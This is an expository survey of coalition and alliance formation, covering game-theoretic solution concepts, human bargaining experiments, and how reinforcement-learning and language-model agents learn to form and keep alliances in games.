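# Coalition and alliance formation by learning and language-model agents: the experiments and how to judge them

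## The games, the terms and what theory predicts

Coalition formation is a branch of game theory about players who can gain more together than apart. They have to settle who joins whom and who gets what at the same time. Parties without a majority face this problem after an election, and so do companies that each make only some of a product's parts. A coalition is a group of players who act together and share what they gain. An alliance is a coalition that rests on promises or habit, so its members can break it. Economists have run coalition games with volunteers since the 1950s, and computer scientists now run them with programs as the players.

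Some of these programs are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. In a coalition game, such an agent observes the state of the negotiation (who has how many votes, what offer is on the table) and picks an action, such as proposing a split or accepting one. Its reward is its share of the prize, and over many games it shifts towards the actions that earned more. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained agents at DeepMind this way, each learning only from its own observations and reward. But the other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can correctly treat the others as part of the environment while their behaviour stays fixed, but not once they all change together. Researchers often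 rely on self-play, which means training or testing agents against copies of themselves or agents trained with them. The split that such a group settles into may therefore depend as much on which agents trained together as on the game itself.

A language-model agent is a language model that is given the rules, reads messages, and replies with messages and moves. Its goal usually comes from an instruction, with no reward and no learning during play. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), for example, representatives bargain over plans with different payoffs for their constituencies. Every action is a separate call to the same model, and each representative is instructed to maximize its own constituency's payoff. An agenda setter makes an opening offer, two peers make simultaneous counteroffers, and the agenda setter then chooses the final offer, which goes to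 a vote under majority rule or unanimity. The vote counts even when a representative votes against its own payoff. An odd result can therefore have at least two causes, because the model may have misread the payoffs or failed to follow the instruction to be selfish, and we can't tell which from the final split.

### What the experimenter decides

Whoever designs a coalition experiment fixes which groups can win, how the players negotiate, whether their agreements bind, and what goes into the record.

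Negotiation can take different forms even when the prize and the groups that can win it stay the same. In one of the games that Bachrach and colleagues built, a player proposes a team and a split, and if anyone on the team refuses, a new proposer is chosen at random. In another, agents move around a grid, stand together on coloured patches and each demand a share. The game ends when the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the prize. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) let three people chat for five minutes.

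These choices affect the result. Suppose two players alternate in proposing how to split a prize, and each refusal multiplies its value by a discount factor δ. In equilibrium, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1+δ), which is two thirds when δ is 0.5 and almost exactly half when δ is 0.99. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a negotiation result published without its protocol and discount factor "reports almost nothing". That is a strong claim, but it is hard to dispute for this game.

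An agreement is binding if the rules of the game enforce it. In Bachrach and colleagues' first game, agreements are binding because the game pays out as proposed once the team accepts. In the board game Diplomacy they are not, since players may promise anything and then do something else. Of the two games, Diplomacy is therefore the only one where it makes sense to ask whether agents keep their word.

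The minimum record of a game is the final split and the list of members. Sorting these outcomes into categories requires some arbitrary cutoffs. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) use 5% of the prize. In their three-player games, a proposal is dictatorial if both of the other players would get less than 5%, a minimal winning coalition if exactly one would get at least 5%, and a grand coalition if both would. A player offered 4% therefore counts as left out. They classify a proposal as egalitarian if the shares within the coalition differ by no more than 5% of the prize.

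### Votes of 3, 1 and 1

The characteristic function gives the total gain $v(S)$ that each possible coalition $S$ can secure. In a voting game, $v(S)$ is always 1 or 0, since a coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its members' total weight reaches a quota.

Suppose A has 3 votes, B and C have 1 each, and the quota is 4. A and B together have 4 votes, as do A and C, and all three have 5. A alone has only 3, and B and C together have only 2. The table holds a 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and a 0 for every other coalition. {A, B} and {A, C} are minimal winning coalitions, meaning they win but would lose if any member left. A is a veto player because no coalition can win without A.

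A party's bargaining position depends more on which coalitions can win than on how many votes it has. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of a parliament with two parties of 49 seats and one of 2, where forming a government takes 50 seats. Any two parties can govern together, but none can govern alone, so the party with 2 seats is in the same position as the two larger ones.

The core is the set of divisions of the prize from which no group of players could do better by leaving. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s share, the shares must add up to $v(N)$, the worth of all the players together, and every coalition $S$ must receive at least $v(S)$. In the game with A, B and C, the only division in the core is (1, 0, 0), which gives A everything. If B received even 0.01, A and C would have at most 0.99 between them and would do better by leaving, because they can secure 1 by themselves. The same argument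 rules out any share for C. A is a veto player, and in games where every coalition is worth 0 or 1, the core is empty unless there is one. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (Elkind and Pasechnik, 2008) restates this well-known result. A coalition's shortfall is what it could secure alone minus what it receives. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It always exists, and in this game it is also (1, 0, 0).

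That answer is a little suspicious because it depends on B and C underbidding each other down to nothing. B and C cannot win without A, but if they stuck together, A could not win either, since 3 votes are not enough. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, calls such a group a blocking coalition. The core gives this threat no weight because B and C earn nothing on their own while they carry it out. But if they could trust each other, they would bargain with A as a single player. Each side would need the other, so it would not be surprising if the pair got half the prize. An experiment on alliances should be able to detect whether this happens.

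The Shapley value takes a different approach. It gives each player its average added contribution over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, the bracket is what player $i$ adds on joining $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players it is easier to list the six orders. B turns a losing group into a winning one in the order A, B, C, and C does so in the order A, C, B. In the other four, A arrives second or third and completes the majority. So A gets 4/6 and B and C get 1/6 each, or (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

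Shapley justified his formula by a set of fairness conditions. The shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get the same share, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. With a further condition on adding games together, only this formula satisfies them all. The conditions don't make it a prediction of how a single game will end. If A and B strike a deal and leave C out, C gets 0, not 1/6, so the Shapley value can describe such games only on average.

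There are also rules of thumb for how a coalition pair such as A and B might split: equally, or in proportion to their votes. Political scientists call the proportional rule Gamson's Law, and the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) treats it as the popular rival to bargaining theory. The last two rows below average the results of these rules over many games in which A picks B and C equally often.

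| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core and nucleolus | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A and B split equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A and B split by votes | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Equal split, average over many games | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Split by votes, average over many games | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

"The agents' behaviour matches theory" is therefore meaningless unless the theory is named, because any share for A from a half to the whole prize is close to what some respectable rule predicts. Suppose an agent in A's seat averages 0.70. That is close to both the Shapley value and a split by votes, which has nothing to do with marginal contributions. It would take many games to tell the two apart from averages alone, but the difference would be clear at once in the individual games, because under a split by votes B gets either a quarter or nothing, and never a sixth.

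### Equal votes and a random proposer

If all three players instead have one vote each and the quota is 2, any two can win. For a division to be in the core, each pair must hold at least 1, so the totals for the three pairs must add up to at least 3. But the prize is 1 and each player belongs to two pairs, so those totals add up to only 2, and the core is empty. Whatever division two players agree on, the player they left out can offer one of them more. The Shapley value still exists and gives each player 1/3.

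Predicting what happens in an actual game requires a protocol, usually the model that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen player proposes a division of the prize, and the players vote on it. If the proposal gets enough votes, the game ends and everyone receives the agreed share. Otherwise, the prize's value is multiplied by the discount factor δ, and a new proposer is chosen at random.

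Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, derives the solution in a few lines. Call a player's expected payoff at the start of any round $v$. A player who refuses an offer can expect $\delta v$, so that is the price of a vote. With three players the proposer needs one extra vote, buys it for $\delta v$, keeps $1-\delta v$ and gives the remaining player nothing. Each player proposes a third of the time, is the chosen partner a third of the time, and goes without a third of the time. Hence

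$$v=\tfrac13(1-\delta v)+\tfrac13\,\delta v+\tfrac13\cdot 0=\tfrac13.$$

If the players are patient (δ close to 1), the proposer keeps 2/3 and the partner gets 1/3. With $n$ players and $q$ votes needed, each partner gets $\delta/n$ and the proposer keeps $1-(q-1)\delta/n$.

So everyone earns 1/3 on average, which is the Shapley value, even though every game leaves one player with nothing. Reports of experiments are easy to misread on this point, so it helps to distinguish two quantities. The average share is what a player wins on average over all games, counting zero when it is left out. The share within the coalition is what it receives in the games in which it belongs to the winning coalition. In the game with equal votes, a player belongs to the winning coalition two times in three and receives 1/2 on average when it does, so its average share is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Three agents who always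 share equally also have an average share of 1/3, so that average alone doesn't show whether anyone is being left out.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, apply the model to unequal votes of 3, 2 and 2, with 120 points to divide and at most 20 rounds. With a quota of 5, the player with 3 votes has a veto, and the characteristic function is the same as for A, B and C. In the last round any proposer can take everything, since refusal leaves all three with zero, so each player expects 40 points. One round earlier, the veto player expects 53.3 points, because the others need its vote to pass any proposal. Its expected share rises with the number of rounds left, reaching 118 points in the first round, even though the winning coalitions are the same throughout.

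Patience has a similar effect when there is no last round. Solving the same kind of equations for A, B and C gives A an expected share of (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). As δ approaches 1, this share approaches 1, which is the core outcome. At δ = 6/7, A's expected share is exactly 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. These shares are the Shapley value, so an experiment with that discount factor would produce data that match it by coincidence.

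Drawing proposers at random also affects the predicted split. Agranov and colleagues consider three players with equal votes who know in advance who will propose in each of three rounds, and who receive fixed payoffs if all three proposals fail. Because the last proposer could expect a large share if bargaining reached the third round, the second proposer would strike a bargain with the first proposer instead and leave the last one nothing. Knowing this, the last proposer has no reason to refuse zero in the first round, so the first proposer takes the entire prize, except in one knife-edge case. Under a random draw, the first proposer would keep two thirds.

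The solution with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 also assumes that strategies have no memory. Squintani shows that if players can condition on what happened earlier, any division can be an equilibrium when there are at least five players and they are patient enough (δ above 7/8 for five players), because the others can punish a proposer who departs from it. Language-model agents commonly see the earlier messages, so it's not obvious why they should reach the memoryless solution. Even memoryless strategies can leave more than one set of expected payoffs possible, as Evdokimov (2026) shows in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* with a three-player example where coalitions differ in worth.

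### What to measure

Four measurements matter in any study of this kind: the split, its stability, exclusion, and transfer to new conditions.

To judge a reported split, a reader needs the average share, the share within the coalition, the protocol, and the named rule the researchers compare the shares with. It also helps to check whether a simpler rule, such as an equal split, would have fitted just as well.

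Stability has more than one meaning. When agreements are binding, an outcome is stable if no group could have done better by leaving, which is the condition for the core. When they aren't, one can measure how often members break their promises, or whether the same partners ally in game after game. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) starts from players' preferences over groups, so the natural test is Nash stability, meaning that no single player would prefer to join another group or be alone. In the majority game with equal votes, some group can always do better under a different division, so if agents keep to one alliance, something other than the game's payoffs must explain it.

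Exclusion concerns who gets nothing, how often, and whether it is always the same player. Strong players can be left out as well as weak ones. As Evdokimov notes, including a player means giving up that player's expected payoff, so a strong player can lose its place to one who expects less, if that player is enough to complete the coalition. B and C can be left out because, unlike a veto player, they aren't needed in every winning coalition.

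Transfer is whether the behaviour survives a change of partners, wording, votes or protocol. The games of Drouvelis and colleagues suggest a test. Train agents on votes of 3, 2 and 2 with a quota of 5, which gives the player with 3 votes a veto, then lower the quota to 4 so that any two players can win. An agent that has learned which coalitions win should stop offering extra to the player with 3 votes, whereas one that has learned only to favour the player with the most votes will continue.

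## How people divide the gains in coalition bargaining experiments

Four mathematicians, Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering, published the first laboratory tests of coalition theory in 1954. Volunteers played several small games and took home money in proportion to what they won. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that the theories received mixed support. The players were more cooperative than the theories predicted. According to *Personality and Cognitive Differences Affecting Three Person Negotiations* (2015), the four researchers suspected that players feared being left out, and noticed that talkative players got into coalitions more often.

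They also advised later experimenters not to keep the same players together, because a series of games then turns into one long game. They recommended giving players unequal positions, since players in equal positions can always fall back on an obviously fair split. Later experimenters often didn't follow one or the other of these recommendations.

### A monopoly on right shoes

*Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining* (Murnighan and Roth, 1980) describes an experiment in which people played the game with votes of 3, 1 and 1, but with shoes in place of votes. Player A owned a right shoe and everyone else owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points and a single shoe for nothing, so A was a veto player who needed one partner. The 250 students played in groups of three to seven. They bargained by exchanging slips that named a partner and a split, and half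 the groups could also send written messages. Each group reached at least ten agreements, with everyone keeping the same position throughout.

In groups of three, the veto player averaged 67.8 points without messages and 57.7 with them. The core predicts 100 in both cases, and the Shapley value predicts 66.7. The Shapley value closely fits the result without messages, but it doesn't explain why messages lowered the veto player's average by about ten points. The average with messages is slightly closer to 50, which the veto player would get if the two weaker players bargained as a pair and the two sides split the points evenly. The weaker players would need messages to form such a pair. They may also have used messages to appeal to fairness, since 11 of the 50 agreements with messages included all three players, compared with 3 of 50 without.

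In larger groups, the veto player had more possible partners and received a larger share. In groups of seven without messages, that share rose from 73 points in the first bargain to 99.6 in the tenth. The underbidding on which the core depends therefore does happen when six people who cannot communicate compete for one place in the coalition. When players could send messages, the veto player's share did not rise significantly over time, and it averaged 78.8 points in groups of seven.

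These averages come from only five groups per condition, and the students received course credit for taking part, not money. Four times, a veto player demanded almost nothing, such as 1 point out of 100. Murnighan and Roth replaced these bargains with later ones because the players did not seem to be following the instruction to maximize their points. Replacing them is defensible, but it moves the averages towards the core.

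Murnighan and Roth's earlier study, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), varied information as well as messages. Groups of three played the same kind of game under six combinations of the two. Messages tended to lower the veto player's payoff. So did announcing how the winners had split the prize, although Murnighan and Roth later described the effect of information as small. Averaged over all six conditions, the veto player received about 65 points, close to the Shapley value. But that average depends on which conditions the experiment included, and it would have been higher with more groups that played without messages.

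### What proposers keep

Most of the later evidence comes from experiments on the Baron-Ferejohn model, in which proposers are drawn at random. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2025) pools the data from every experiment through 2018 on the majority-rule version of the model. The results broadly match the theory. Minimal winning coalitions are the most common outcome, proposers ask for more than they offer others, and most groups agree without delay.

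Proposers keep much less than equilibrium predicts. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, had groups of five students divide $60. Each student had one vote, a proposal needed three votes, and the $60 did not shrink with delay. In equilibrium, the proposer keeps 60% and gives two partners 20% each. Proposers kept only 39% in the minimal winning coalitions that formed, where just three players got a share. Very few agreements gave everyone a share. Among students who came back for a second session, the frequency of minimal winning coalitions rose from 77% to 94%, but the proposer's share rose only to 40%.

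Only 41% of offers between $12 and $13.99 won the recipient's vote, compared with 89% of those between $18 and $19.99. If the two partners vote independently and a failed proposal leaves the proposer with an expected $12, the average share, then a proposer who tries to keep $36 earns about $16 on average, while one who tries to keep $24 earns about $21.50. This rough calculation suggests that proposers who kept 40% were bargaining sensibly, given how people voted. Voters cared most about their own share and were not defending the players who got nothing. The number of people included in a proposal made no detectable difference to their votes.

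Fréchette and colleagues compared this protocol with demand bargaining, in which players take turns, in random order, demanding a share of the prize. A coalition forms once players with a majority of the votes have made demands that total no more than the prize. They also ran both protocols with one large player holding three votes and four small players holding one each. The table shows what the first mover received in minimal winning coalitions, as a percentage of the prize.

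| First mover and protocol | Predicted | First session | Returning players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, offers | 60 | 39 | 40 |
| Equal votes, demands | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Large player, offers | 86 | 72 | 67 |
| Large player, demands | 75 | 64 | 81 |
| Small player joined by large, offers | 57 | 47 | 52 |
| Small player joined by large, demands | 25 | 36 | 35 |

In theory, when votes are equal, the first mover's share should be 27 percentage points lower under demands than under offers. Among returning players, it was about 6 points lower. The figures for large players are less reliable, because only three returning students held that position under offers and two under demands.

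Fairness seems to explain part of the gap. A second version of the game with unequal votes let the large player keep only a third of its winnings, as though it had to share them with two party colleagues. This doesn't change the equilibrium, but when a small player made the offer and the large player joined, the large player's share rose from 53% to 72% in first sessions. People apparently cared about how much a player would keep as well as how many votes that player had.

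Political scientists have tried to use data from real governments to infer which of the two protocols better describes coalition talks. When Fréchette and colleagues ran the same regressions on their laboratory data, the results looked much alike under both protocols. The regressions distinguished the protocols only when the data came from simulated players who followed the theory.

### Harder games and earlier commitments

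Equal splits become more common when it is difficult to work out who is in a weak position. Agranov and colleagues varied the length of their three-player games from one round to three. At Caltech, students who offered a minimal winning coalition to the weaker partner kept an average of 77% in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Equal splits made up 9%, 7% and 62% of these offers, respectively. At the University of California, Irvine, where students have lower average scores on standardized mathematics tests, equal splits were already common in two-round games. Nearly two thirds of the offers to a single partner in those games went to the player who was stronger in theory, and 63% of those were equal splits.

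A general taste for fairness can't explain the equal splits in the longer games, because students from the same universities readily exploited weak partners in the short game. Each longer game also reduces to a one-round game for a player who can work out what would follow a rejection. But voters also began to care about fairness in the longer games, so offering an equal split was close to the best a proposer could do. An equal split by a language-model agent is therefore hard to interpret, since it could come from a preference for fairness, trouble with backward induction, or a correct guess that others will reject anything else. Shortening the game to one round would help to separate the first explanation from the other two.

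The order in which players commit also matters. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) divided 432 students into groups of three or four parties. Each vote belonged to a real person. A representative negotiated for each party and its members shared the proceeds equally, so a large party could reasonably claim a large share.

In one version, representatives exchanged non-binding proposals for a minute and could then agree on a split. A party's payoff depended mainly on its pivotality, meaning how useful it was for forming different majorities. Pivotality had an estimated weight of a little over half, compared with 37% for the party's share of the votes. In another version, representatives could use the first minute to commit to partners, and only those partners then negotiated the split, so a party inside a coalition could no longer threaten to leave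 for a better offer. The weight on vote share rose to 69%, and the weight on pivotality fell to 19%.

Even parties with good alternatives had a reason to make such a commitment, because it protected them from being left out. Groups used it a third of the time in the first round and every time from the seventh round on. When groups had to wait a minute before they could either commit to partners or agree on a split, the option to commit made no difference. Experiments in which agents choose a team before discussing shares are therefore likely to produce splits close to vote shares, regardless of how well the agents understand bargaining power.

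### How long coalitions last

A game that ends with the first agreement can't show whether partners stay together. Tremewan and Vanberg (2015), in *The dynamics of coalition formation*, had 72 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points per second. Each possible division was a circle on the screen. While two players had the same circle selected, all three received the amounts it specified, and any player could switch at any time. If nobody agreed, the payments paused, so delay didn't reduce what players could earn. Everyone played 20 games, with new partners each time and without chat.

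| Division, last ten games | Share of time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| 6, 6, 0 | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Uneven, one player gets nothing | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Uneven, all three get something | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

Players spent two thirds of the time in coalitions of two, up from 46% in the first ten games. These coalitions were short-lived. When an equal pair broke up or changed its split, the next agreement was most often between the excluded player and one of the former partners. The equal three-way split lasted much longer than the equal two-way split overall, and longer in seven of the eight sets of participants who played among themselves. It accounted for 20% of the time but, judging from the average durations, only about 6% of the agreements.

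Players showed some loyalty in the first ten games. Each better offer that a partner had turned down made a player about 6 percentage points less likely to accept a tempting offer from the third player. This effect disappeared in the last ten games, when 78% of acceptances gave the accepting player at least as much per second as the previous agreement. A lack of loyalty in agents should therefore not be treated as a departure from normal human behaviour.

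But coalitions do persist in another kind of repeated game, where the identity of the agenda setter links each bargain to the next. In a laboratory version, the same members stayed together, with the same shares and the same agenda setter. Such stable coalitions cannot occur in the memoryless equilibrium, but they can be an equilibrium if players may take even one piece of history into account.

### Choosing a human baseline for agents

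Comparing language-model agents with theory alone can mislead, because people depart from the theory too. In the five-player game with equal votes, proposers are predicted to keep 60%, but human proposers keep 40%. Agents that also kept 40% might look generous or bad at bargaining if they were compared only with the prediction, even though they were behaving like people. Agents that kept 60% would match the theory, but this would show only that the other agents accept 20%. The same proposals would usually have failed among the students in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment.

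The human figure has to come from the same bargaining protocol as the agents' result. An average of 35% for the first mover is ordinary under demand bargaining but low under offer bargaining. Free chat is harder to allow for because it can move outcomes towards the theoretical prediction or away from it. Baranski and Morton found that communication moves outcomes closer to equilibrium in the Baron-Ferejohn model, whereas messages in the veto game moved them away from the core. This is probably because players with equal votes can use messages to underbid each other for a place in the coalition, while the weaker players in the veto game can use them to stop competing. In the two experiments of *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining*, talk of fairness led three-party groups towards equal division, and competitive talk led them away from it. Agents that negotiate in open conversation should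 therefore be compared with people who did the same.

Players' experience can affect a comparison between agents and people as much as the protocol does. Baranski and Morton found that experience moves outcomes towards equilibrium, and much of the change can happen within an hour. In Fréchette and colleagues' game with equal votes and offers, minimal winning coalitions made up 71% of outcomes in the first three rounds and 86% in the last three of the same session. Reinforcement-learning agents that have played thousands of games should be compared with experienced players. The right comparison is less clear for a language-model agent that starts every game afresh, because it has had no practice but its training data may have included descriptions of the game. Reporting human results from both early and late rounds would at least show whether the choice matters.

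Experimenters pay people so that they care about their own share, and an agent's reward or instruction is supposed to serve the same purpose. Experimenters should also make clear whom the agent is earning for. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, each agent represents a constituency, so it is more like Kamm and Siegenthaler's party representatives than like a student who has three votes and keeps all the money. The experiment with the large player's take-home pay suggests that people would treat a representative quite differently from a player who keeps the money.

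Finally, the human and artificial players should have the same chance to get to know their partners. Fréchette and colleagues and Tremewan and Vanberg shuffled their groups after every round. Agents in self-play may meet the same partners throughout training, an arrangement Kalisch and his colleagues warned against. If such agents form a lasting alliance, the proper comparison is with people who also keep meeting the same partners.

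## Getting reinforcement learners to form alliances

The agents that Bachrach and colleagues trained did not need to trust each other, because the game divided the reward as the team had agreed. In an alliance, a partner can accept a favour and give nothing back, which makes alliances hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose two of three players could both gain by helping each other, leaving the third worse off. Early in training, all the agents act more or less at random, so helping doesn't make an agent more likely to receive help. An agent gives something up when it helps, so each one learns to stop, and after that no agent meets a partner that returns favours.

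### The alliance dilemma

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem precisely. In a two-player game where each player can cooperate or defect, each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S but players still have a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

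An alliance dilemma can arise in a zero-sum game with three or more players. It occurs when two players face a social dilemma once the policies of all the others are fixed. Those two can gain by cooperating at the expense of the rest, even though no outcome of a zero-sum game is better for everyone than another.

One of the paper's examples is a game called Matching. Players X, Y and Z each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. (The payoffs always add up to 1, which is strategically the same as adding up to zero.) Suppose Z stubbornly plays 0. X and Y then face this game, with X's payoff first:

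| | Y plays 1 | Y plays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X plays 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| X plays 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If X and Y both play 1, they take everything and Z gets nothing. Suppose Y plays 1 with probability $h$. X then earns $h/2$ by playing 1 and $h/2+(1-h)/3$ by playing 0, so playing 0 is better unless Y is certain to play 1. The reason to defect is fear that Y will play 0, since X gains nothing by betraying a partner who plays 1. When Hughes and colleagues traced how gradient learners would change their policies, both ended up playing 0 and earning 1/3 each, unless they started in the alliance, with both certain to play 1.

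In a second game, Odd One Out, the odd player takes the whole prize, and three matching choices again give 1/3 each. If Z always plays 0, then X and Y each want to be the only one playing 1. If both play 1, Z is the odd one out and wins everything. The learners tended towards this outcome, although small differences in starting points or learning rates could lead them to other outcomes. If X and Y have to use the same policy, their best option is to match Z three quarters of the time, which earns them 3/8 each. Taking turns to be the odd one out would earn them 1/2 each on average, but they would have to coordinate.

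To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games. Two random numbers set what the odd one out receives, $p$ for playing 1 and $q$ for playing 0, and the other two players split the remainder. For each game they tried 11 policies for the stubborn player. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games and a strict one in 12%. (Their wording could also mean 12% of the games with a dilemma.)

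A short calculation gives nearly the same figures. If the stubborn player always takes the same action, a dilemma exists when $p$ and $q$ are both above 1/3, which creates greed, or both below 1/3, which creates fear. With $p$ and $q$ uniform between 0 and 1, that covers 5/9 of all games. The strict dilemmas are those with both below 1/3, which make up 1/9 of all games. So the 54% follows quite directly from how the games were built, and it is weak evidence of how often alliance dilemmas occur in larger games or in markets.

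### Gifting, with and without contracts

Hughes and colleagues also built a toy model of economic competition called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. The game ends when no player has any chips of their own colour left. The player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it.

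If all three players throw their chips away, they tie at zero and get 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium, because giving a chip to a rival only helps the rival. Two players who swap chips can tie for first and get 1/2 each, but each would do better by accepting a chip and then throwing its own away.

Three agents that learned independently soon stopped giving chips, and the game ended in a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one agent with a program that copied the gifts of one of the other two. That agent learned to give, and the pair shared the prize. Independent learners can therefore learn to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates, but in this game they didn't learn to reciprocate on their own. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022), an overview of DeepMind's research, limits the finding to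 "simple models of economic competition". That seems right, since the evidence comes from one learning algorithm in one small game, along with the two matrix games.

The proposed remedy was a contract channel, which works as follows at every step of the game:

1. Each player makes an offer that names a partner, the action the player promises to take and the action it wants in return. It can also offer nothing.
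2. The environment compares the offers. If two players have described the same exchange, they have a contract.
3. The environment blocks all other moves for those two players, so they have to do what they promised.
4. On the next step, every player sees which contracts the others offered.

The agents get no reward for signing contracts, so they learn both what to offer and how to play from the game reward. When only two of the three agents had the contract channel, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three had it, they competed to be in the winning pair, and their rewards fluctuated during training. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts also collected more chips, which is not surprising because a contract to swap gifts guarantees its signatories a chip.

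In a second version, the environment no longer forced agents to make the move they had agreed to. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to carry it out and lost 1 point if it didn't. Since the whole prize was worth 1 point, an agent that won it by breaking its contract would end up with zero.

The fine created a new learning problem. Untrained agents break contracts by accident, so they first learn that signing leads to fines, and by the time they can keep a contract they have stopped signing them. Hughes and colleagues therefore made the agents' hands "tremble" during training, meaning that the environment repeatedly picked two agents without a contract, chose a contract at random and made each agent propose it with a probability of at least one half. The agents first learned to throw chips away, and even signed contracts to do so. Later they discovered contracts for exchanging gifts,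 and pairs began to win 1/2 each while the third player got nothing. The agents gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some still broke their contracts.

When agreements were backed by punishment, agents could break them, but the environment still acted as an outside enforcer that recorded every promise, detected every breach and collected the fine. DeepMind researchers later tried contracts between agents in Diplomacy, a much larger game.

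### Training under uncertain loyalties

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) changed the agents' rewards during training but kept the rules of the game the same. At the start of each episode, the training program randomly divides the agents into groups of one or more. Each agent's reward becomes a randomly weighted average of the rewards of everyone in its group, including its own. In one episode an agent might receive 70% of its own reward and 30% of another agent's, and in the next it might receive only its own.

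The agents see only a noisy estimate of these weights. Each agent is told how noisy its own estimate is. The noise levels differ, so one agent may know that it and another agent are partners while the other has little idea. Baker hypothesized that an agent that can't tell a friend from a rival will learn to respond to what the other agent does. For the tests, Baker removed the shared rewards and the noise, and told the agents so.

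The agents have already experienced selfish episodes by that point. With two players, the program groups them together half the time and apart half the time, so in half of the training episodes they share no reward, though they rarely know this for certain. Baker cites Kreps and colleagues, who showed in 1982 that rational players will often cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round if they are unsure of each other's payoffs.

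The first test was a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained on their own rewards alone always defected. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with copies of themselves. Their cooperation was conditional, since they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

A three-player version tested for reputation. Two agents played at a time while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, then paired it with a program that had defected or cooperated throughout. The agent usually treated the program as the program had treated others, even though they had never played each other. In a harder test, an agent first built a relationship with a cooperative partner, then faced both that partner and a constant defector. It cooperated more with its partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some training runs,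 but the effect was far from reliable.

Baker also varied what the two agents knew during training, which gives the best evidence for why the method works.

| Noise in the two agents' estimates | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Different noise levels, separate estimates | Cooperate with each other and retaliate against a constant defector |
| Same noise level, separate estimates | Cooperate with each other, but often with a constant defector too |
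| Same noise level, same estimate | Always defect |

The agents had to know different things; noise alone was not enough. Earlier versions of the agents also took an agent's place 10% of the time, and reciprocity was much less stable without them. Reciprocity never appeared when agents in a group shared their rewards equally and knew it. In two games about maintaining a common resource, however, random sharing worked just as well without uncertainty.

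### Teams of two

The closest test of alliances is a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, every player picks another player or sits out. Two players who pick each other get 2 points each. A player whose pick is not returned loses 2 points, and the player they picked gains 1. Sitting out earns nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob have been picking each other, and then Alice and Eve pick each other while Bob still picks Alice. Alice gets 3 points, 2 from her new partnership and 1 from Bob's pick, and Bob loses 2. That is more than the 2 points Alice used to get each round, although she would also have got 3 by staying with Bob while Eve picked her.

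Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with Baker's method paired up, and their partnerships usually lasted for nearly the whole episode. They had four unrewarded steps before each round to choose partners, which must have helped. Teams were more stable when agents had trained under greater uncertainty, and when training split them into separate groups instead of giving every agent a stake in all the others' rewards. Baker reports how many agents found a partner and how long pairs lasted. With five players, at least one is always without a partner, and we can't tell from these averages whether it was the same agent each time.

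Oasis is a more complex test, set in a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. Agents lose health constantly, regain it by eating and can attack each other. An agent that dies loses 100 points and stays at the edge of the area for 100 steps before it can return. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among the selfish learners. Agents trained with Baker's method died less often, and in some conditions one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode.

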